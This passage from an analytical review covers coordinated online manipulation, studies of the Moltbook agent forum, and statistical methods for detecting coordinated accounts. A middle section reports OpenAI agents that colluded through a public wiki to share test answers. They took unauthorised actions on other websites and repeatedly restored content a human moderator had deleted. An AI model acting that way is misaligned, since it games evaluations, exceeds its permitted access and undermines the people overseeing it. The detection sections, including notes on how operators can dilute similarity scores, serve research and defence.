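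These networks only partly fit the survey's description of colluding users as people who control their own accounts. A Hublaagram customer could leave by changing the password, but until then the service decided what the account liked. Hublaagram was therefore closer to one operator using a million customers' accounts than to a federation. Pods are closer to a federation, because each member does the work and can stop at any time, even if an organiser sets the rules.

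Instagram's countermeasures show how much these services depended on verifying results. When Instagram blocked excessive follows immediately, the services noticed and reduced their activity to just below the limit. When Instagram instead let the follows through and removed them a day later, the services carried on as before, both in a six-week test on 10% of accounts and in a one-week test on 90% of them. Still, after a few months of immediate blocking, Hublaagram could no longer deliver likes reliably and stopped taking payments.

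### Credits, purchases and informal exchange

Members of credit exchanges don't have to share their passwords. According to Dutta and Chakraborty, members earn credits by engaging with other people's content and lose them when others engage with theirs. Credits also let someone who helps one member get help from another.

Paid markets remove the need for an alliance, because buyers don't have to share the seller's aims, return the favour or deal with the seller again. *Paying for Likes?* (2014) tested sellers of Facebook likes, the most expensive of which charged $70 for 1,000 likes from around the world and $190 for 1,000 from the United States. A decade later, *DarkGram* (2024) identified 3,342 posts advertising fake engagement on 68 Telegram channels, which together covered 57 platforms. The clients behind Turkey's fake trends seem to have bought them in much the same way.

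Without enforcement or payment, reciprocity is much weaker. Some services that DeKoven and colleagues studied automatically followed strangers to get follows in return. Between 10% and 16% of those strangers followed back, even though the services chose people who seemed likely to. Only 1.5–3.9% of likes brought a like in return.

People who publicly promise to follow back form a looser kind of alliance. Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024), in *#TeamFollowBack*, found 12 communities of such accounts in 12 countries. Some of the communities had a clear political agenda. The follow-back accounts were newer and had more followers than other accounts.

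### Do states coordinate with one another?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among accounts linked to 13 states in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*. They used Twitter's public archive of 84,262 accounts that the company had attributed to state-backed operations, which included about 120 million tweets. They counted every repost, reply, mention and quote that linked one state's operation to another's.

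Wang and colleagues looked most closely at two pairs of states. In the first, 56 Cuban and 62 Venezuelan accounts interacted 6,469 times, and many of the accounts belonged to named teams with their own administrators. In the second, nearly 97% of the interactions between 329 Iranian and 54 Russian accounts were reposts of the Russian accounts. In 10 of the 13 states, cross-border activity followed a substantially different pattern over time from activity within the state's own operation, which the researchers took as a sign of separate, planned operations.

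The study's weakness is its stated assumption that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. There are more ordinary explanations. One of the Russian accounts posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans, and an Iranian account interested in American politics could have reposted it without any agreement between the governments. The Cuban and Venezuelan teams spent much of their time promoting their own members, so their accounts may have met in something like a follow-back community. The interactions were also very rare. The published counts add up to 36,139, or about 0.03% of the tweets.

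Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the claim by adding a comparison with organic accounts that had discussed the same topics during the same period. They examined replies and reposts between states, and five kinds of similarity: sharing the same posts, links or hashtags, reposting the same sources within ten seconds, and writing similar text. For replies and reposts, they scored how suspicious each account's behaviour towards another state was:

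$$\text{suspiciousness}=\frac{r}{t}\cdot\frac{r}{m}$$

Here, $r$ is how often the account reposted or replied to that state's accounts, $t$ is its total number of reposts or replies, and $m$ is the number of original posts by those accounts. An account scores highly if it devotes much of its activity to a small foreign operation. The researchers then tested whether the state-backed accounts tended to score higher than the organic ones.

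None of the 197 tests gave a statistically significant result. The state-backed accounts ranked higher than the organic ones in only nine tests, and the lowest p-value among those was 0.39, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The pairs Cuba and Venezuela, and Russia and Iran, were not among the nine. The pairing of Qatar with the combined operation of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspicious in the raw counts, but Wang and colleagues say that much of that operation's activity targeted Qatar, so some of the interaction may have been hostile.

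Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, cite this result as an example of how accounting for organic activity can change a conclusion. The result removes the main support for the earlier claim, at least for the states tested, but does not show that states never cooperate. The tests compare whole groups of accounts, so they could easily miss a few dozen that cooperate among thousands that do not. States could also agree to cover different topics, which might produce neither interactions nor similar posts. If the two kinds of account behaved alike, about ten of the 197 tests should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. None did, which suggests that this comparison was a demanding test of the original claim.

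The comparison also left out six of the original 13 states, including Saudi Arabia, Serbia and Indonesia, because Pantè and colleagues had organic data for only some operations. Both studies treat Egypt and the United Arab Emirates as one unit because Twitter said that people in both countries had managed much of the activity. That activity may be the best candidate for a joint operation in the archive, but neither study could test whether it was one. Twitter's description doesn't establish that the two governments shared control, since a single contractor could have worked in both countries.

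### Federations of AI agents

None of the AI operations described above that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed is a documented case of independently owned agents working together to manipulate trends. Most served one company, institution or individual. Control of the MEK-linked operation may have been looser, but the people involved shared a single agent and a political cause. Too few cases have been exposed to show whether independently owned agents work together this way elsewhere.

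Language models could make federations easier or less necessary. An agent could record which partners had helped, check their posts and negotiate whose topic comes next, which would make cheating easier to notice. But if the same models make convincing accounts cheap to build and maintain, the operator with 300 accounts can create the other 200 instead of finding a partner.

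## What happens on networks where the accounts are AI agents?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents have thousands of different owners, and people can read the forum but not officially post on it. Nobody gave these agents a common aim, unlike in the simulations, where researchers did. Several research teams have searched the forum's records for coordination and found many agents acting alike, but little evidence that the agents had agreed to do so.

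### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit. AI agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on posts and vote them up or down, and each agent has a reputation score called karma.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents join Moltbook. They usually join through OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, typically reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents with different owners can therefore behave alike even if they never interact.

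Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). Far fewer agents took part, with the largest count of those that posted or commented reaching 174,458 for January to March. Most soon left. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data on 9 March.

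Some of the supposed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were people. Security was so weak that anyone with basic technical knowledge could pose as an agent, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. People staged one viral post in which an agent seemed to be urging others to develop a secret language.

Vote counts were unreliable too. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the first nine days, when about 27,000 agents were active. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every active agent, and three others had more than 580,000 each. Someone may have faked these scores, because another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Accounts that never posted could also have voted. In the larger collection that runs to 9 March, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook had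 presumably removed the inflated votes or the posts.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired both founders for its AI research division (Cyprus Mail, 2026). No measurements of the forum appear to have been published since then, so the figures here describe its first weeks.

### What MoltGraph measured

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure what coordination achieves on Moltbook. Their dataset covers 30 days, from 28 January to 26 February, and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It also includes 31 snapshots of the posts displayed in the forum's feeds.

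In the study's main analysis, a coordination episode is at least five different agents acting on the same post or comment within 10 minutes, with overlapping windows merged into one episode. There were 5,479 such episodes on posts, involving an average of 8.78 agents and lasting about four minutes.

In principle, the actions include votes, but Price and colleagues point out that Moltbook's public interface shows only vote totals, not who voted. MoltGraph also has 158,924 engagement records, almost exactly the number of its posts and comments combined (158,965), so the records cannot include individual votes. The episodes must therefore be bursts of comments.

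Mukherjee and colleagues report that 98.33% of episodes lasted less than 24 hours. This is unsurprising, because a rule that looks for actions within ten minutes will mostly find short episodes. It also conflicts with the reported average duration of four minutes. If the other 1.67% lasted a day or more, they alone would bring the average to at least 24 minutes. The four minutes may be a median.

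To see whether coordinated posts did better, the researchers compared them with posts from the same submolt, published at about the same time, that had no episode. They calculated the difference as

$$\text{lift}=100\times\frac{\text{average for coordinated posts}-\text{average for matched posts}}{\text{average for matched posts}}.$$

Coordinated posts had 506% more comments and upvotes in their first five days. Their exposure, measured by how often they appeared in the feed snapshots, was 243% higher.

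### Is the 506% built into the definition?

Much of the difference in early engagement between coordinated posts and matched posts comes from how coordination is defined. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents acted on it in a burst early in its life, and the count of early engagement includes that burst. The matched posts had no such burst.

The published totals give an idea of how much this matters. If each episode concerned a different post, the bursts account for at least 48,106 comments (5,479 × 8.78). That leaves at most 53,394 comments for the other 51,986 posts, or about 1.03 each. Suppose the coordinated posts received nothing at all beyond their bursts. The lift in comments would still be

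$$100\times\frac{8.78-1.03}{1.03}\approx 750\%.$$

This is higher than the reported 506%, perhaps because the matched posts were busier than average or because the researchers also counted upvotes. Either way, the 506% figure is not evidence that the bursts attracted further engagement.

Matching can make the two groups similar in submolt, time and author activity, but it does not solve the problem because only one group had bursts of comments. It also does not account for how interesting a post was, which could produce both a burst and later comments. A fairer test would count only the engagement after each burst and compare these posts with others that had received the same number of comments more slowly.

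The exposure figure is less circular because it is based on snapshots rather than comments. But agents comment on what they see in the feed, so a post may have attracted a burst of comments because it was already prominent. The 31 snapshots are also sparse. They are at most 12.5 hours apart, so they cover no more than 16 of the 30 days. They contain 3,100 appearances of posts in total, yet the paper reports that 87% of the 5,479 coordinated posts appeared at least once, which would require at least 4,779 appearances.

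The two headline figures are also the highest of six that the researchers obtained by varying $k$ and $\Delta$. The others range from 352% to 487% for early engagement and from 102% to 185% for exposure. When the researchers left out accounts linked to the platform, the headline figures fell to 365% and 105%, and more than half of the coordinated posts dropped out of the comparison.

Five agents commenting within ten minutes is weak evidence of coordination on this forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among posts that received comments, the median time to the first comment was 55 seconds. Programs that watch the same feed will often comment on the same post within minutes without coordinating. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that coordination can be harmless and present their results as associations rather than causal effects.

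### Two estimates of coordinated accounts

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) put the share of "puppets", meaning coordinated inauthentic accounts, at 66.1%. Both studies flagged an agent if it showed any of four signals, but the two sets of signals were very different.

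| | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 January to 5 February | January to March |
| Agents flagged | 3,734 of 27,270 | 115,232 of 174,458 |
| Repeated text | Identical text under different names | Near-identical text from one agent or a group |
| Shared timing | Two agents active in mostly the same ten-minute windows | More than ten agents in one thread within five seconds |
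| Other signals | Numbered versions of one name; replies to one's own posts | More than 847 posts; at least three posts in a row less than a second apart |
| Agents with three or more signals | 20 | 32 |

Nearly all of the higher estimate came from two signals: rapid posting, which flagged 98,504 agents, and repeated text, which flagged 80,960. High volume flagged 410 agents and synchronised posting only 27. An agent can post quickly or repeat itself on its own, so these two signals mainly detect automation, which is little reason for suspicion on a forum for AI agents. When Lu and colleagues required two signals instead of one, the share fell to 37.0%.

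The lower estimate is closer to a measure of coordination, because it counts repeated text only when it appears under different names. But it also includes 1,183 agents that replied to their own posts. If self-replies were not counted, the share could be as low as 9.4%.

The periods the studies covered also matter, because the shorter study ended before 11 and 12 February, when agents published up to 148,897 posts a day. Much of the forum's largest submolt consisted of formulaic messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and an agent that posted several of them would count as repeating itself.

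Lu and colleagues inspected 200 flagged accounts and judged that 94% were puppets. Reading an account's posts can confirm that the account is repetitive, but can rarely show that the same person runs other accounts.

Ownership records don't settle whether Moltbook had bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts, each with its own agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms because only eight of 106,916 linked X accounts had more than one agent. But about 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers, as one might expect if people had opened them just to register agents.

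MoltGraph, by contrast, links 2,328 agents to an X account belonging to Moltbook's creator, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to maintenance and testing. But in the 108,490 profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, at most 1,582 agents could be linked to all eight shared accounts combined, so at least one dataset is probably wrong about which agents belonged to whom. The 2,328 agents include all ten whose posts attracted the most discussion. If the link is real, the people running the forum were behind its most discussed posts, but the link could also come from a default value in the data.

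### Did the agents or their owners start it?

Within days of the launch, agents were discussing how to govern themselves and had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Price and colleagues caution that no one can tell from public records how much of this came from the agents and how much from their owners' prompts.

Several patterns suggest that the agents' owners were directing some of the activity. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively. One group of accounts used 141 numbered versions of the same name. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted a cryptocurrency called Nano in the same few submolts.

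In the largest case, 136 names posted the same message 2,411 times to create units of a token called CLAW. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues treat this as a single coordinated operation, which it may have been. But the message was a command in a fixed format, so separate owners who each wanted the token would also have posted identical text.

Moltbook's checklist and rules explain other things the agents did together. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to compare activity before and after each change. When Moltbook restricted new agents on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because other posts were also declining. Posts fell by 48% after Moltbook redesigned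 the checklist around 1 March.

Agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, unless the checklist included it as an explicit step. The changes to the files were not controlled experiments, and Moltbook's servers may have enforced some of the limits directly. But the changes show how one file can change the behavior of thousands of agents at once, much as a shared prompt did in the simulations.

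The agents show little of the reciprocity that trading favours depends on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, and that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads.

### The agents that shared a wiki

Stronger evidence that agents can begin to cooperate without instructions comes from DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents began using it as a message board. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, discovered this in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and told Reuters it had found more than 15,000 edits. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models,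 and OpenAI has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

The agents wrote for one another rather than for an audience, and they were not trying to make any topic popular, so this was not trend manipulation.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents that were brought together by a shared timed test and traded answers. The test had several rounds of web research questions, so an agent could save time by reading an answer that another had already posted. Agents also told one another which round they had reached and asked for updates.

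Unlike separate operators, these agents seem to have had almost no reason to cheat one another. Posting an answer took little effort, and nothing suggests that an agent lost by helping another. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) recounts the investigators' description of an agent that sacrificed some of its own performance to help one that had fallen behind.

In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes the agents as models in training that worked out they could edit public wikis. The investigators were less sure that the models were in training, because they could not tell whether the test was part of training or an evaluation.

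The investigators call this collusion, which they define as cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend. The agents colluded explicitly, by exchanging messages, but they were not a federation because they apparently all belonged to OpenAI. They hid little of their activity, and a volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June. The moderator spent weeks deleting them and restored the front page at least nine times. At least 53 agents recreated content that the moderator had deleted.

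Within days of the report, researchers had identified at least 12 websites besides DseWiki where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

### What went wrong in analysing the wiki's logs

The messages clearly show that agents cooperated, so the wiki is a useful test of whether statistics can detect coordination. Murtuza analysed the public logs, which contain 14,591 revisions and 3,103 named agents, and describes four mistakes that had corrupted the first results.

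The most serious flaw made coordination look certain regardless of the data. Murtuza had listed pairs of edits made to the same page close together in time, then counted how many pairs came from two different agents. To test whether chance could explain the count, a program shuffled the agents' names across the edits 2,000 times and counted again. But the list already excluded pairs by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as evidence from the start, and no shuffle could exceed that total. The test gave a p-value of about 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles.

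Murtuza then rebuilt the list regardless of who made the edits, leaving out the least active agents and the busiest general pages. Different agents made the edits in 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.55%). This was significantly fewer than expected by chance, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row.

However, the corrected test could hardly have detected coordination. If all 606 agents it covered had edited equally often, two random edits would come from different agents 99.8% of the time, so there was almost no room for a higher figure. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power.

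Another mistake was to give each edit only the first label that fitted. Most edits got the same broad label, so four rarer kinds of behaviour seemed never to have occurred. The search for messages between agents also missed many at first. It used ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" and found only 33 revisions. After reading some of the posts, Murtuza added terms the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort", and the count rose to 4,320, or 31.6% of the revisions analysed.

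Errors in combining the files hid the agents' reactions to the moderator. Page names were formatted differently in two files, so the program matched none of the 5,217 deletions to a page's history. Correcting the names allowed it to match 3,969 of them. Murtuza had also removed agents that made few edits too early, discarding many that had appeared briefly to restore a page.

The last problem was that nearly every visiting agent edited the wiki's busiest pages. Including eight of these pages increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share of pairs from different agents to 95.17%. Murtuza first tried removing the busiest pages from the whole analysis, but that also removed the front page, where the agents and the moderator had fought hardest.

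In the corrected analysis, Murtuza reports that pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and suggests that deleting pages discouraged the agents. But if the moderator tended to delete pages soon after a burst of edits, activity would probably have fallen anyway.

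## How is coordination found in records of behaviour?

The agents on the wiki left messages that anyone could read, but investigators of social media usually have only a log of which account did what and when. They therefore look for accounts whose actions match more closely than those of independent people would.

Early detectors judged each account separately, using features such as posting frequency and profile details to estimate whether software ran it. A group can escape these detectors if each account looks normal by itself. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* that an account that changes its username is unremarkable, but several accounts that take turns using the same usernames are probably working together.

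Bot detectors also miss coordinated people. Pacheco and colleagues checked the bot scores of coordinated accounts in three case studies. These accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the cases most of them looked human. A bot detector would probably have struggled with the compromised accounts in Turkey too.

### The standard procedure

Pacheco and colleagues combined earlier ways of comparing accounts into one general procedure, which many later detectors follow in some form. The procedure does not need training examples from known operations.

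1. Choose a modality, such as reposts. This is a guess about how the accounts coordinate, and a wrong guess can miss a whole operation.
2. List which account acted on which item. Analysts usually drop accounts with few actions, because two accounts with one repost each look identical if they happen to share it. This also drops accounts that an operator uses sparingly.
3. Give rare items more weight. Thousands of unconnected people may repost a celebrity, so a match on that post means little.
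4. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts. Simple counts of shared items favour very active accounts. Measures that compare each account's whole mix of items avoid this, but an operator can lower the score by adding unrelated activity.
5. Keep only the strongest links. A low threshold links strangers, and a high one breaks up real groups.
6. Extract groups. The simplest rule puts accounts together if any chain of links connects them, so one accidental link can merge two groups. Many algorithms look for densely linked communities instead, but they typically place every account in some community, whether or not it coordinates with anyone.
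7. Inspect the groups by hand. The earlier steps cannot distinguish fans from a paid campaign, so a person has to, and knowing that the software flagged an account may bias that person's judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 accounts, and accounts A, B and C have each reposted four posts. All three reposted one post that 900 accounts shared. A and B also both reposted two posts that no other account reposted. Only one account reposted each of the remaining posts.

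A common weighting scheme is TF-IDF, which search engines use to find distinctive words. It multiplies the number of times an account acted on an item by the logarithm of how rare the item is:

$$w_{u,i}=f_{u,i}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_i}$$

Here, $f_{u,i}$ is how often account $u$ reposted item $i$, $N$ is the number of accounts, and $n_i$ is the number that reposted the item.

| Post | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Reposted by |
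|---|---|---|---|
| Popular post | 900 | 0.105 | A, B and C |
| Two rare posts | 2 | 6.215 each | A and B |
| Unique posts | 1 | 6.908 each | One by A, one by B, three by C |

Cosine similarity then compares two accounts' lists of weights. It multiplies the weights of each shared item, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i w_{u,i}\,w_{v,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{u,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_{v,i}^2}}$$

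The result is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for accounts with nothing in common. For A and B, it is

$$\frac{0.105^2+2\times 6.215^2}{0.105^2+2\times 6.215^2+6.908^2}\approx 0.62.$$

A and C share only the popular post, so their similarity is about 0.0001. Without the weights, the two figures would be 0.75 and 0.25. The popular post alone would also link 404,550 pairs of accounts, 81% of all pairs in the dataset.

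The example also shows how an operator could hide coordination. If A and B each reposted ten more posts that no other account shared, their similarity would fall from 0.62 to 0.13, even though they had coordinated just as much.

The weighting partly hides large operations. If a hundred accounts had reposted the two rare posts, those posts would no longer be rare, and the similarity of A and B would be only 0.18. This effect is weaker in a dataset with many more accounts, where a hundred is still a tiny share.

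### Five early case studies

Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five sets of Twitter data, with a different modality each time.

| What the accounts had in common | Rule for linking two accounts | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Both had used the same username | 7,879 linked accounts |
| Images of the Hong Kong protests | Top 1% of similarities | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
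| Hashtags before the 2018 US midterm elections | Same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily groups |
| Reposts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | Top 0.5% of similarities | Groups for and against the organisation |
| Times of posts about cryptocurrencies | Top 0.5% of similarities, using half-hour intervals | Groups promoting particular coins, and many spammers |

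Usernames gave some of the clearest evidence of coordination. One group of six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as fundraisers for both sides. In another case, 23 accounts took the same name within five days.

The hashtag study shows why someone has to inspect the results. On one day, the largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever gun violence killed someone. The accounts were coordinated, but the users may simply have supported the cause. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal intent.

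In the cryptocurrency study, the researchers checked the groups by hand and found that precision was low, because much of the activity was unrelated to cryptocurrencies. Many of the accounts behind that activity were still coordinated, as spammers or advertisers, so whether they count as errors depends on what the analyst is looking for. The prices of three coins rose after bursts of synchronised tweets in December 2017, but the researchers warn that such rises are hard to attribute to any one cause.

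None of the five studies measured recall. The researchers could check the accounts they flagged, but they did not know how many coordinated accounts they missed.

### How long the time window should be

Many detectors link two accounts only if they act on the same item within a certain time. Suppose 900 accounts repost a popular post at random moments during one day. If the day is divided into hours, about 16,900 pairs of accounts will repost in the same hour by chance. With ten-second windows, about 47 pairs will still match. Real reposts cluster soon after a post appears, so the actual numbers would be higher.

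In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 state-backed operations whose members Twitter had identified. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within the window, then looked for groups in which most accounts belonged to the operation.

No single time window worked for every operation. In the Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria datasets, such groups appeared in more than 80% of windows, even short ones. In the Armenian dataset and one of the two Venezuelan ones, they almost never appeared in short windows. Longer windows revealed slower operations but mixed in more organic accounts and gave analysts more groups to inspect. For one Chinese operation, the average number of groups rose from about three with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows.

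The precision figures overstate how well the method worked in short windows, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows that contained at least one group dominated by the operation. Windows in which the method found only groups of organic accounts did not lower the figures.

Fixed windows can also separate two reposts made a second apart if one falls just before the hour and the other just after. Overlapping windows should solve this, but they made little difference to precision or recall. The researchers had already merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which may have solved most of the problem.

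### Where to set the threshold

Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% or 1% of links in three of their studies. A percentage cutoff always keeps some links, even when no accounts are coordinating. If 1,000 independent accounts all overlapped a little by chance, keeping the top 0.5% of pairs would still leave about 2,500 links.

As the threshold rises, one large mass of linked accounts breaks into many small groups. Pote and colleagues chose thresholds beyond that point, where the number of groups had stabilised.

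One study compared the apps that accounts in known operations had used to post, and its method kept only accounts with identical patterns of app use. That left 1,747 accounts in 91 groups, but some groups combined accounts from different countries' operations. One contained both Russian and Venezuelan accounts, because both operations had automated their posts through a commercial service called Twibble.io. Another contained accounts from Turkish, Saudi, Chinese and Iranian operations that had used Twitter's app for Mac computers. Even a perfect match therefore does not show that two accounts have the same controller.

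### Combining several modalities

An operation may share links one week and hashtags the next, so many newer detectors compare several kinds of action. The simplest way to combine them is to connect two accounts if any one kind of action connects them. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) took this approach and then removed accounts that were poorly connected to well-connected ones. Removing accounts this way gave an F1 score 0.17 higher, on average, than removing weak connections did. Combining several kinds of action did not improve detection of every operation, but it made the method work on a wider range of them.

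Pote and colleagues found that such combined networks can become too dense to be useful. In every network in their data, at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts were linked, so having many links hardly distinguished an account. They kept only links unlikely to arise by chance, then scored each account by the largest number of modalities that linked it to any one other account.

Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of an operation scores higher than a randomly chosen organic account, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC across 26 operations was 0.56 with five modalities, and adding the apps raised it only to 0.64.

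Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the time window with a gradual decay. In each modality, the strength of the link between accounts $u$ and $v$ is

$$w_{uv}=\sum_k\sum_{\Delta t}\frac{e^{-\beta\,\Delta t}}{n_k-1}$$

where $k$ runs over the items both accounts used, $\Delta t$ is the gap between one account's action and the other's next action on the same item, and $n_k$ is the number of accounts that used the item. The rate $\beta$ sets how quickly evidence fades. If it is 0.1 per minute and only these two accounts used the item, a two-minute gap adds 0.82 to the link and a thirty-minute gap adds 0.05. If 900 accounts used the item, both amounts shrink by a factor of 899.

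The researchers built separate networks for hashtags, reposts, mentions and web links. For each, they chose the $\beta$ at which the network divided most cleanly into groups, and then searched for groups across all four. Keeping the networks separate makes it harder for coordinated accounts to hide, because random activity in one network does not obscure the groups in the others.

In a simulation with six coordinated accounts and 40 organic ones, analysing a single modality split the coordinated accounts into two groups when they took turns being active. Adding a second modality put them back in one group. However, the organic accounts acted at random times, so unlike real people, they never rushed to the same news.

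Other detectors combine behaviour with text. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) looked for accounts with similar characteristics that pushed similar narratives. They tested the method on five operations whose members made up a tiny share of the accounts. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. It was 1.3 to 4.8 times as high with both kinds of evidence as with either alone.

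The method also beat a naive baseline by a factor of 76 to 580, but its actual scores may still be low because the baseline can be close to zero. If one account in a thousand belongs to an operation, random guessing scores about 0.001, so a 76-fold improvement would give only 0.076 and a 580-fold improvement a respectable 0.58.

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) also combined posting times with text in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*. They treated accounts used in information operations as rare anomalies, and their method beat the alternatives they tested on five datasets.

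### Learning from known operations

Another approach is to train a classifier on accounts whose status is already known. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) started with a network of similar accounts and used a program called node2vec, which takes many random walks through the network and positions accounts close together if they tend to appear on the same walks. A classifier then learned which positions belonged to members of a Chinese or an Iranian operation. A version that tracked how behaviour changed over time consistently did better than those that ignored time.

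Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2025), in *IOHunter*, combined a language model, which supplies information about what accounts write, with a graph neural network, which describes each account using its own features and those of its neighbours. An ordinary-looking account can therefore become suspicious because of the accounts it is connected to. Minici and colleagues tested the system on operations from six countries and report that it clearly outperformed existing methods, including when it had few labelled examples or had to recognise an operation it had not trained on.

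That last test matters most in practice, because a new operation has no labels yet. Classifiers can also go out of date when operators change tactics, and it can be hard to explain why they flagged an account. Pacheco's procedure at least lets an analyst point to the posts that two accounts shared.

### How the 26 labelled datasets were made

Detectors are hard to compare unless they are tested on the same data. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides data on 26 operations that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors. The operations range from 5 accounts to 3,658. For comparison, the researchers also collected over 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts.

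The positive labels came from Twitter, which had removed the accounts and published their complete histories. Some posts in those histories have nothing to do with the operation, for instance because an operator took over an existing account. The datasets also leave out operations that Twitter never found. If Twitter caught the accounts because their coordination was conspicuous, the datasets favour detectors that look for conspicuous coordination.

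To find organic accounts for comparison, Seckin and colleagues searched for accounts that had used the same hashtags as each operation on the same dates. They collected up to 100 posts by each account from the matching date. An organic account may therefore be represented by a single day and an operation account by several years, so a detector could tell them apart by the time span of their posts rather than by their behaviour.

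The comparison accounts matched some operations much better than others. They used a median of 31% of an operation's hashtags, but the share ranged from 3% for one Iranian operation to 73% for a Venezuelan one. An operation that avoided hashtags might have no good comparison accounts.

Some of the accounts labelled organic may also be coordinated. If an operation used #crypto, for example, the search could have picked up a group of cryptocurrency spammers. A detector that found those spammers would be right, but the evaluation would count them as false alarms.

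The 26 operations are not all separate either. Twitter's documentation suggests that nine of the datasets could be merged into four, which would leave 21. Seckin and colleagues kept them separate so that other researchers could decide whether to merge them.

### Twenty methods on the same data

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues compared 20 detection methods on all 26 datasets. Fifteen were versions of earlier methods, and five were the team's own. None was trained on the labels, so the comparison left out classifiers such as IOHunter. The table gives the average rank of eight methods, where 1 would mean that a method came first on every dataset.

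| Method | Links accounts that | Rank by weighted precision | Rank across six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware, four modalities | act alike across hashtags, reposts, mentions and links | 3.12 | 5.10 |
| Synchronised mentions | mention the same user within five minutes | 3.38 | 4.74 |
| Synchronised hashtags | use the same hashtag within five minutes | 5.58 | 5.18 |
| Time-aware reposts | repost the same posts, especially close together | 5.85 | 5.67 |
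| BLOC | have similar sequences of actions and pauses | 8.23 | 7.06 |
| Text similarity | publish similar wording at about the same time | 12.19 | 10.53 |
| Hashtag sequences | use the same hashtags in the same order | 13.35 | 12.94 |
| Shared reposts | repost the same posts within a week | 15.35 | 15.04 |

The researchers' own combined method came first by weighted precision, a measure they devised for the study. For each group, it takes the share of accounts that belong to the operation, then averages these shares, giving more weight to groups with more members of the operation:

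$$\text{weighted precision}=\frac{\sum_k n_k p_k^2}{\sum_k n_k p_k}$$

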